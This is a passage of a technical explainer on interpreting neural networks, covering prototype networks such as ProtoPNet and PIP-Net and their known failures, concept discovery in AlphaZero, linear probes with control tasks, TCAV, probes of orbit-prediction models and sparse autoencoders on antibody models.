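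Their appendix also shows that they tuned the method on the measure they later used as evidence. They tried 125 combinations of rescaling, rotation and shifting on the goldfish class in ResNet-18 and kept the one with the highest path similarity, 0.564. This is less serious than tuning on the test itself, because goldfish is not among the 11 classes and they did not use InceptionV1 to choose the combination. But a method selected for high path similarity will tend to score well on it, and the version of Olah's method they compared it with was not tuned this way. An independent check would need a different measure. Replication by others would also help, since both authors worked at Leap Laboratories, a company that sold a tool of this kind.

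The prototypes did suggest errors that could be tested. The one for "academic gown" showed a light-skinned face, so Tagade and Rumbelow collected 50 photographs of lighter-skinned people in gowns and 50 of darker-skinned people. ResNet-18 recognised the gown in 72.5% and 60% of them respectively. With groups this small, the difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points and could be due to chance. (Nor can 72.5% be a share of exactly 50 images, so the number scored must have been different.)

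A second prediction came from the prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, which showed much less of a face. Accuracy on mortarboards fell from 92.3% in pictures without a face to 70.5% in pictures with one, while the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. Tagade and Rumbelow do not report how many photographs they used for this test. They acknowledge that they have no solution to the fooling circuits of Geirhos and colleagues, which can make a generated image show something unrelated to the class.

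### Building the comparison into the model

A generated prototype is a guess about how a classifier works. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, wanted a classifier whose explanation would be part of its calculation. Their network, ProtoPNet, can classify a bird only by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of birds from its training set. It does so in four steps:

1. **Patch.** Convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 embeddings, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
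2. **Distance.** Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between it and each of the 49 embeddings, by subtracting number from number, squaring the differences and adding them up.
3. **Similarity score.** It converts each distance to s = ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
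4. **Class weight.** It multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for each class and adds the results to get the class's logit.

The score falls steeply as distance increases. With ε = 0.0001, it is 9.21 for a perfect match, about 2.40 at d² = 0.1 and 0.41 at d² = 2. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a sigmoid function that keeps every number in the grid between 0 and 1. With 128 numbers, d² could therefore in principle reach 128, so these distances are all short. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is 0.0001, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31.

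Suppose a network has two classes with one prototype each, and a photograph scores 2.40 for class A's prototype and 0.41 for class B's. At the start of training, the weight is 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The logits are then 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.41 = 2.20 for A and 0.41 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.79 for B, which gives A a probability of about 95%. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on reasoning such as "it is A because it doesn't look like B". If those weights reach zero, the logits are 2.40 and 0.41, and A's probability is about 88%.

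Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its convolutional layers and its prototypes together. The training objective rewards correct answers, pulls some patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the right class, and pushes all the photograph's patches away from prototypes of other classes. The resulting prototypes are lists of numbers that may match no real image. The second stage therefore replaces each prototype with the closest embedding of a patch from a training photograph of its class, so an inspector can look at that patch. The third stage adjusts the class weights.

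Replacing the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that it won't if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, that lead must be about 14 in the logits, so the theorem covers only very clear cases. The sensible check is to measure accuracy before and after the replacement.

On CUB, a standard collection of images of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers, and it was slightly more accurate with two older designs. The comparison step therefore need not reduce accuracy much. It also makes part of the explanation faithful by design, because the network calculates the logit from the similarity scores and weights. But people see two image patches side by side rather than the 128-number embeddings that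 the network compares. These pictures are faithful only if a high score means that the patches look alike and the highlighted area produced the score, and both assumptions have failed in tests.

### When a high score does not mean a likeness

The two-input detector from the first section shows how the first assumption can fail. Its hidden units give (0, 1) and (1, 1) the same embedding, (0, 0). If ProtoPNet's comparison were applied to those embeddings, (0, 1), a case with one warning sign, would get the maximum score of 9.21 against a stored case of (1, 1), which has two. The other case with one sign, (1, 0), would score only 0.69 against the same prototype, because h2 is active only for (1, 0).

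Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, produced equally odd matches in trained ProtoPNets. In one bird photograph, a head prototype matched the bird's head. After they changed some of the photograph's pixels by at most 8 parts in 255, too little for people to notice, the prototype matched the stomach with an even higher score, while the network still named the right species. They repeated this on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move any of the five best-matching prototypes to any other place. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another.

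Somebody has to design such noise, so it matters mainly where people have a motive to deceive. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran an experiment that needs no attacker, in which they applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. This might happen if a developer collected data from two sources. The compressed pictures look almost the same as the originals. A ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18 was right 80.2% of the time when the test photographs had the same compression as the training data, but only 44.8% of the time on the original, uncompressed test set, where similarity scores for the matching prototypes also dropped sharply.

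The network had learned to use traces of image compression to recognise species, but its explanations showed birds' heads and wings. An inspector would have had no warning of the problem from the display. This is more worrying than the stomach example because the explanation looks sensible and the picture contains the bird part it points to.

An inspector can run the same test on any prototype network she has inputs for by saving copies of the test images with different compression, brightness or sharpness and checking whether the same prototypes still match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) turns this idea into an explanation method that changes an image's hue, contrast, saturation, shape or texture and records how much each change lowers the similarity score. The inspector can then learn, for example, that colour matters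 for a prototype of blue feathers but texture doesn't. However, the method can only test properties that someone chooses to vary, and the paper didn't include compression.

The known remedies for the two failures differ in how much they affect accuracy. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rate of the stomach attack from 99.5% to 34% in the ResNet-18 version, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing a random half of all training images, whatever their class, affected accuracy much less, leaving it at 74.7% on the test set with compression and 76.3% on the original one. It also made the prototype scores more stable, though Hoffmann and colleagues say it did not solve the problem completely.

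### When the highlighted patch is the wrong one

The rectangle that ProtoPNet draws on a photograph comes from a grid of only 7 by 7 scores. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest values and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. If those pixels form two separate groups, the rectangle also covers the area between them. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show a case where the high scores are all on the background but the rectangle includes part of the subject. They draw an outline around the high-scoring area instead. The program always finds a top 5%, even if no part of the photograph is close to the prototype, so the score should always appear next to the picture.

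A more basic problem is that enlarging the grid treats each score as if it depended only on the matching square of the photograph, about 32 pixels wide. But each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring positions, so after many layers a single grid cell may depend on the entire image. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the area each cell depends on but never uses the result.

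They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They traced the highest score back to individual pixels instead of enlarging the grid, using either gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image or Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), which distributes the score backwards layer by layer. They then deleted the pixels each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured the change in the score. Deleting the pixels found by tracing changed the score more than deleting those found by enlarging the grid.

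In one example from Xu-Darme and colleagues, the usual display suggests that ProtoTree is comparing tree branches, but the traced version shows that the bird also contributes to the score. An inspector who trusted the usual display might report that the model relies on background when it doesn't. More precise maps greatly reduced this apparent bias. The researchers also cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise patches had the opposite effect, hiding a real dependence on artefacts such as watermarks. Several later networks, including Deformable ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool, share ProtoPNet's code and could have the same fault.

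More faithful maps are not always easier to understand. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues found in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* that PRP tended to highlight edges. For a duck called the red-breasted merganser, the prototype showed the back of the head while PRP highlighted the beak. The PRP map may accurately reflect a score that depends on several parts at once, but it doesn't give the reader the simple explanation that the two patches seemed to offer.

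### What people can do with prototypes

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also showed 15 people the prototypes for each of ten everyday classes, such as airliner, toaster and snowmobile, and asked them to choose the matching class. Participants chose correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with ProtoTree's. But when they judged the prototypes one by one, they unanimously considered only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's useful for identifying the class. The first test was easy because participants needed only one good picture out of ten to guess the class, and the classes were as different as a toaster and a mosque.

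Many of the prototypes repeat each other. Five of the ten for the western grebe, a water bird, show its neck. To test whether cluttered photographs caused this, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues generated simple scenes with three classes, each defined by three solid shapes. ProtoPNet classified the scenes accurately, but its prototypes still repeated each other, and all those for one class showed only background. The network is trained to tell the classes apart, and nothing in that training rewards it for covering every shape.

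In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested whether prototypes from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with other kinds of visual explanation, help people notice a model's mistakes. Participants tended to trust the explanations even when the model was wrong, and the explanations did not help them enough to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Any explanation that is more plausible than faithful to the model's reasoning carries this risk.

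Davoodi and colleagues criticise that study for testing only two prototype networks on one dataset, asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and hiding the activation values that the model uses. The study also used the default rectangles, which can mislead for the reasons above. Davoodi and colleagues instead ask people to choose between prototypes. In one experiment, participants see two prototypes from different methods and pick the one that better shows an identifying part of the subject. Two of every ten pairs are controls to catch careless answers. The researchers applied this design to six prototype networks and one other method, using images of birds and cars and a small set of cat and dog images.

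Choices between pairs are more reliable than ratings, but they only rank the methods, and the better of two prototypes may still be useless. They also measure whether a prototype makes sense to people, and the JPEG experiment showed that this is not enough. A study of an inspection tool should therefore include cases where the model is wrong, or right for a bad reason, and count how often people notice.

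### Repairs to the design

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues attribute the mismatch between scores and appearance to an assumption in the training of ProtoPNet and related networks. The training pulls all images of a class towards the same prototypes. If a class contains every picture with either a sun or a dog, such a network can put suns and dogs close together in its embeddings and cover both with one prototype, which helps it classify images but means nothing to a person.

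PIP-Net first learns prototypes without using the class labels. It takes two altered versions of the same photograph, for example with different colours, and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. A second training term makes the network use all its prototypes, since otherwise it could assign every patch to the same one. The network then learns the classes. Each prototype gets a presence score between 0 and 1, and each class adds up the scores of its prototypes multiplied by weights that cannot be negative, so a class scores 0 if none of its prototypes is present. If two prototypes have presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 5 and 3, the class scores 4.5 + 2.4 = 6.9.

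On the bird collection, the best version of PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy with about 495 prototypes, while ProtoPNet reached 79.2% with 2,000. A typical PIP-Net decision used about ten prototypes, four of them for the predicted species. Nauta and colleagues also measured *purity*, which is how consistently a prototype's ten best-matching patches contain the same labelled body part. On test images, purity was 0.93 for PIP-Net and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. With the older ResNet layers used for ProtoPNet, PIP-Net reached only 0.65, so part of the gain comes from newer convolutional layers.

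High purity shows that a prototype's patches share a part, but not that the network responded to that part. PIP-Net reads its patches from a convolutional grid, so Xu-Darme's warning about the area behind each cell applies here too. The deliberate alterations help only with the kinds of variation they include. Nauta and colleagues also note that PIP-Net registers whether a prototype is present but not how many times it appears, so it cannot separate classes that differ only in a count.

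The point system lets PIP-Net give near-zero scores to unfamiliar images instead of forcing them into a class. With thresholds set to accept 95% of pet photographs, a version trained on cats and dogs also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested whether the distance to the nearest prototype in ProtoPNet could also flag unfamiliar images. After training on 150 bird species, this method scored 95.8% at separating birds from house numbers, where guessing would score 50%, but only 69.1% at separating the known species from 50 new ones. Distance to a prototype therefore works reasonably well for detecting inputs of the wrong kind, but poorly for detecting species the network has never seen.

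Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, criticise the use of a single stored example. A patch from a blue jay could stand for its colour, its shape or the texture of its feathers, and one point in the embedding space cannot show which. Their network, ProtoFlow, represents each prototype as a cloud of points. It computes embeddings with a normalising flow, a network whose steps can all be reversed exactly, so an inspector can pick points from the cloud and turn them into images. Two different images can never have the same embedding, whereas (0, 1) and (1, 1) share one in the detector. But images with nearby embeddings may still look different to people, and the picture at the centre of a cloud can be vague, like the one in their bird example, which is only roughly bird-like.

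These repairs assume an honest developer. In *Birds look like cars* (2025), Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone can manipulate a prototype network so that it explains its classification of birds with pictures of cars. An auditor who receives a prototype network from its owner should therefore recompute each prototype's embedding from the training photograph it supposedly comes from, rather than accept the stored pictures as evidence.

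### Finding examples of a concept the model already has

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted to know whether it had learned ideas that strong players don't have but could learn. Nobody can name such an idea in advance, so they could not ask experts to label examples of it. They let the model's own choices supply the labels:

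1. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search considered and rejected, and find a direction in its activations that separates them. (The next section explains how researchers fit such directions.)
2. Collect the positions that express this direction most strongly. These are the concept's prototypes.
3. Train a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the prototypes. Keep the concept only if this student then improves on other prototypes of the same concept, and by more than it does after training on unrelated positions.
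4. Keep the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games describe it better than patterns from human games do.

The student test is the most useful part of the design for other inspectors. A direction in the activations can separate two sets of positions by accident, and people can find a theme in almost any handful of chess positions. A student network has no such tendency, and training it on unrelated positions provides a matched control. If the student learns nothing that carries over to new positions, the prototypes probably share no teachable idea.

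Four grandmasters then worked with the prototypes in three rounds. They first chose moves in a set of positions without help. Next they saw the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred in those positions. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first.

The result is encouraging, but a study of four grandmasters, with a few dozen positions each, is too small to estimate the improvement precisely. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions, so the improvement might not depend on the particular concepts. The grandmasters may have learned that AlphaZero tends to play quiet or strange-looking moves, and looked for them in the last round. Answers also counted as correct only if they agreed with AlphaZero, which is much stronger than any person, but other moves can sometimes be good too. The concepts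 have no agreed names. Commentators can describe what a set of positions seems to share, but that description is an interpretation and needs to be tested separately.

Using real positions as prototypes avoids the problem that makes generated images unsuitable for chess, since every prototype comes from a possible game. The method requires no change to the model, but the inspector needs access to activations, a large collection of games and, for the student test, the ability to train a second network.

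### Choosing a procedure for a given system

Species identification suits ProtoPNet and PIP-Net best, because the classes differ in visible parts and a birdwatcher can easily see that a head prototype has matched a stomach. Chen and colleagues point out that radiologists also compare suspected tumours with typical ones. But Hoffmann and colleagues expect failures to be more dangerous in medical imaging, because few people can tell by eye whether two patches of tissue should count as alike. Scans from different hospitals may also differ much as the images did in the JPEG experiment, so a developer should test a prototype network on scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. PIP-Net would be a poor choice where the diagnosis depends on the number of lesions.

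In time series, a prototype can be a stretch of signal, such as one heartbeat from a recording. Chen and colleagues mention work that adapted the approach to networks for sequences. Two heartbeats of the same shape can differ greatly in a point-by-point comparison if one is faster or starts slightly later, so an inspector can shift and stretch a recording by small amounts and check that it still matches the same prototype.

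If nobody can retrain the model, the inspector can only generate prototypes or retrieve them. Retrieval is better whenever natural inputs are available, and for board games or proteins it is usually the only practical choice. Generating a prototype is most useful for an image classifier whose owner provides the weights but not the data. The inspector will still need some natural images of her own, because she could test the claim about academic gowns only on photographs of people wearing them.

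## Probes: testing what can be read from the activations

With prototypes, someone still has to identify what the examples have in common. If an inspector already has a property in mind, such as whether a chess player can capture the opponent's queen, she can test for it directly. She trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's activations, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but the probe cannot show whether the network uses that information.

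### Fitting a probe

1. Collect inputs and label each one for the property. For a yes-or-no property, use equal numbers of both answers, so that guessing scores 50%.
2. Run every input through the network and save the activations after one layer.
3. Set some of the inputs aside for testing.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the rest. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero.
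5. Measure its accuracy on the test inputs.
6. Repeat for the other layers, with the same inputs and settings.

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and moving an embedding along it raises the probe's total. Schut and colleagues used such directions to find AlphaZero's chess prototypes. If the property is a number, such as wind speed, the probe predicts its value and is usually scored by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared errors to the squared errors from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

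Probes are usually linear because a more flexible classifier might work out the property by itself. A large enough probe trained on the pixels of a photograph is just another image classifier, and we would learn nothing from its success about the network under inspection.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a probe can do well by memorising its training inputs if the test inputs are near copies of them. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, grouped antibodies with similar binding regions and kept each group within the training, validation or test set. An inspector can likewise keep all recordings of one speaker, or all hourly maps of one storm, in the same set.

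### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to give every input a random label and train the probe again. Nothing then links the training labels to the test labels, so the probe should score about 50% on the test inputs. If it does better, information has probably leaked from one set to the other.

That control cannot detect a probe that memorises, because memorised random labels don't help with new inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed one that can. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to name the part of speech of each word. In their control task, each distinct word received a random part of speech and kept it wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control *selectivity*.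 A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes the word easier to identify. According to the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity means that nobody can tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious. It does not prove that the property is missing.

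Inputs to networks that don't process words can still be grouped, for example by speaker, microphone or protein family. As a control, the inspector can give each group one random label or shuffle the real labels within each group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both controls on language models. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a step-by-step solution will succeed. Activations from early in a solution succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. Shuffling labels among activations from the same position keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the real labels outscored those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and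 perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose most of the synthetic speech in a dataset was recorded through one microphone. The inspector can shuffle the labels "genuine" and "synthetic" among recordings from the same microphone. If the probe does as well with the shuffled labels as with the original ones, it was detecting the microphone rather than synthetic speech.

Two other controls test what the network contributes. In the first, the inspector fits the same probe to the raw input. If the probe does equally well there, the layer has not made the property any easier to read. In the second, she fits it to the activations of an untrained network with the same design and random weights, because even a random layer can make a property readable.

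In the two-input detector, for example, no linear probe on the raw inputs can tell whether exactly one warning sign is present, because it would have to output yes for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the sum ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) is 1 when exactly one sign is present and 0 otherwise. A wide layer of random units will almost always contain enough different combinations of the inputs to allow a similar sum. A linear probe can therefore read a property from a trained layer but not from the raw input, even if training contributed nothing. As a related control, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of their protein model.

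### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the classic study of this kind on a network that doesn't use language. AlphaZero had trained without human games, so it could not have copied human concepts from them. But McGrath and colleagues took the positions for their probes from 100,000 human games. They labelled these positions with the scoring functions inside Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and with 116 functions of their own for features such as pins and forks.

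McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe for every concept after each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, and repeated this at many points during a million training steps. Each block outputs 16,384 activations, and a penalty pushed most of each probe's weights to zero. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw input and to random numbers.

Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. Accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, R² was above 0.75 from the tenth block, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

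In AlphaZero's trained network, probes for checks and for captures of the queen became more accurate over the first few blocks. This fits the network's design, because it takes several convolutions to connect a bishop with a piece at the far end of its diagonal. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate throughout the network, which suggests that it calculates at least one move ahead without the search program.

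Other concepts became less readable with depth. Probe accuracy for Stockfish's total threat score peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. Later blocks may discard this information once they have used it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. An inspector who examined only the last layer would miss this concept. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read from any block.

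Some of the probe's errors reflected a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In 12 of them, the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore what happens next, because its search continues until an exchange is over, but AlphaZero's network has to account for some of it.

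McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions but then sampled positions rather than whole games, so some test positions may be only one move away from training positions. This could raise the scores, although it would not easily explain why they differ so much between blocks and training stages. The penalty could lower the scores. If a network marks a vulnerable queen on whichever square it stands, a probe with few weights may cover only the most common squares and miss the rest.

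McGrath and colleagues also say that a probe may detect something that accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself, and that their method measures correlation, not cause.

### Readable but unused

The detector is small enough to show this error completely. Suppose an inspector asks whether it distinguishes the first sign alone from the second sign alone. The hidden activations (h1, h2) are (0, 1) for the input (1, 0) and (0, 0) for the input (0, 1). A probe that predicts "first sign" whenever h2 is above 0.5 is right every time. But the detector does not use this information, because its output is y = 1 − h1, and setting h2 to zero leaves the output at 1 in both cases.

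Real networks can contain unused information for many reasons. Some of it passes through from the input, and some accompanies a property that the network does need. More data or a better probe won't show whether the network uses the information, so the inspector has to intervene. The section on tracing explains how, and the audit of two speech detectors includes a probe that is 98.8% accurate along a direction with no effect on the output.

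#### Turning a direction into a sensitivity score

*Testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV, is an early attempt to connect a readable concept with the output. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with two sets of examples instead of a labelled dataset. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the inspector collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. Some experiments used only 30 pictures for a concept. A linear probe learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer, and its direction, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector *v*.

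For each photograph of a zebra, the inspector then computes the gradient *g* of the zebra logit with respect to the activations of that layer. The sensitivity is

S = g · v

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If g is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step in the direction of stripes would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is above zero. If that is true of 80 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.8.

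Two sets of random pictures would also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. On two widely used image classifiers, the method confirmed some expected links, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras.

TCAV reveals more about the output than a probe's accuracy does, but the score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny effect on every photograph scores 1. The direction can also include more than the concept. In the detector, the gradient of y with respect to (h1, h2) is always (−1, 0). If the inspector contrasts (1, 0) with (0, 1), the direction is (0, 1), so S is zero and the TCAV score is 0, which is correct.

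Now suppose she contrasts (1, 0) with all three other inputs and takes the difference in average activations as her direction. The other three average (1/3, 0), so the direction is (−1/3, 1) before scaling. S is then about 0.32 for every input and the TCAV score is 1, even though h2 still does nothing. The effect comes entirely from h1, which entered the direction because one of the counterexamples has no warning signs. A linear classifier with the usual penalty on large weights would give a direction tilted the same way. Repeating the test with random sets would not reveal the problem, since most of them would also contain inputs with no signs. Kim and colleagues offer a variant that contrasts related concepts, such as stripes with dots, which is safer when the inspector can think of a suitable contrast.

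### Stored in a form the probe cannot read

A failed probe can also mislead. A linear probe for whether exactly one sign is present gets at most three of the four cases right, whether it reads the detector's raw inputs or its hidden activations. A probe with two ReLU units can find the answer in the raw inputs, but no probe can find it in the hidden activations, because (0, 1) and (1, 1) share an embedding there. The linear probe's score therefore cannot show whether the information is missing or stored non-linearly.

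The same problem arises with networks trained on the board game Othello. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite work in which probes gave different results depending on how the board was labelled. One set of labels records each disc as black or white, and the other swaps the colours depending on whose turn it is. If a network stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs", a disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or theirs and White is to move. This has the same structure as the question about exactly one sign, so a linear probe for "black" can fail even though the network has stored the whole board.

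If a linear probe fails, the inspector can try other labels and a more flexible probe. The flexible probe needs a selectivity check, since Hewitt and Liang found that such probes also memorise much more easily.

### Accurate orbits without Newton

The review *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes models of planetary orbits as the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. It reports that probing found no Newtonian mechanics in models that predict orbits accurately. Vafa and colleagues, who conducted the original study, did not probe activations in the sense used here.

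Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999. They then applied their *inductive bias probe*, which briefly retrains the model on a small amount of data from a new task and examines how it extrapolates. If the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's variables (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), it should extrapolate similarly for systems with similar values of these variables, but it often didn't.

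In another test, they retrained the model to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system. The predictions were poor. They also trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of systems, the best formula made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), where m1 is a mass. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. A comparison model that received the true variables recovered the correct law every time.

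The study gives good evidence that the model did not readily apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks, but it does not rule out that force could be read from the activations. Vafa and colleagues chose retraining partly because a standard probe may find several descriptions of the world in the same activations and cannot show which one the model uses.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the embeddings in Vafa's model, which divides each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and learns a separate embedding for each. The probes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that without an accurate map, a model cannot compute distances and therefore cannot compute gravity, though they acknowledge that the map could in principle be stored non-linearly.

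Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each one received. When the models received two positions, probes recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999, but the R² for the dimensions of the elliptical orbit was only about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The researchers call the first kind of model Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses. The Keplerian models made more accurate forecasts.

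The claim that such models never learn Newtonian mechanics is therefore too broad, since the result depends on how the model receives its data. But Liu's evidence concerns only what can be read from the activations. In the simulations, force depends only on the planet's position, which is also the model's input, so even a probe on the raw coordinates would partly predict the force. The contrast between 0.999 and 0.9 is more informative than either number alone, but it would still take an intervention to show that the first model computes its forecast from the force.

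In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained models so that physical quantities could be read from their activations. They added a small output that had to predict a planet's angular momentum from the activations. The orbit forecasts improved, even though they did not use this output. Across the experiments, however, better physical readings did not always lead to better long forecasts. For video of a pendulum, they also built a model that computes every step of its forecast from physical quantities, using learned equations of motion, so those quantities must affect the forecast. The average error in the angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

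### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels to find features, although people still have to work out what the features mean. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the activations *x* from one layer for a large number of inputs.
2. Encode them as a longer list of features, z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁). In the common TopK version, keep the *k* highest values and set the others to zero.
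3. Decode the features into an approximation of the original activations, x̂ = W₂z + b₂.
4. Adjust the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂.
5. For each feature, look at the inputs that activate it most, and compare it with any labels that do exist.

The three colours from the first section show why this can work. An autoencoder with three features, one for each colour's arrow, can use the test described there as its encoder. If only green is present, only the green feature stays active, and decoding it restores the two original activations. Training without labels can find these three arrows because they let the autoencoder describe most inputs with a single feature. If k is smaller than the number of features that occur together, the description omits some of them.

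Haque and colleagues applied the method to p-IgGen, a small model (four layers, 17 million parameters) that generates antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. They trained TopK autoencoders on 1.8 million antibodies, with 32 times as many features as the layer has units and k set to 32. They then looked for features that matched labels for the six loops that largely determine what an antibody binds to, and for the J gene segment, which encodes the end of the antibody's heavy chain.

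A linear probe on all the features together identified the loops with 99% accuracy, compared with 98% for a probe on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost little of this information. Matching individual features was harder. Haque and colleagues counted a match only if a feature's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was at least 0.2 higher than the score for always answering "yes". In the last layer, 17 features matched the segment J3 and 16 matched J6, but only one matched J4, the most common, and none matched J5.

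If a feature controls the choice of gene segment, amplifying it should change what the model generates. Haque and colleagues took the three features with the highest scores for J4, added a multiple of each one's decoder weights to the activations and generated 1,000 antibodies at each strength. The share of antibodies with J4 did not rise consistently for any of the three. Two of the features respond to amino acids that are the same in every human J segment. The third responds to one that occurs only in J4, so it is a good marker for the segment, but amplifying it apparently does not make the model produce J4. Haque and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder had split the concept into several features, so changing one was not enough.

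Steering worked better with *ordered* autoencoders, which force the first features in the list to capture the broadest patterns. Amplifying one feature steadily raised the share of J4, with a correlation of 0.94 between amplification strength and share, and amplifying another lowered it, with a correlation of −0.98. Ordered features also raised the share of J6 in two other antibody models. These features respond to positions scattered along the sequence, so they are harder to interpret than the TopK features that failed to steer the model.

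The comparison does not isolate the effect of ordering, because the ordered autoencoders had a quarter as many features for the same layer width and were trained on only 100,000 antibodies. Steering shows that amplifying a feature can change what the model generates, but not that the model normally relies on that feature. Steering with a random direction of the same length as a control would help show whether the change is specific to the feature.

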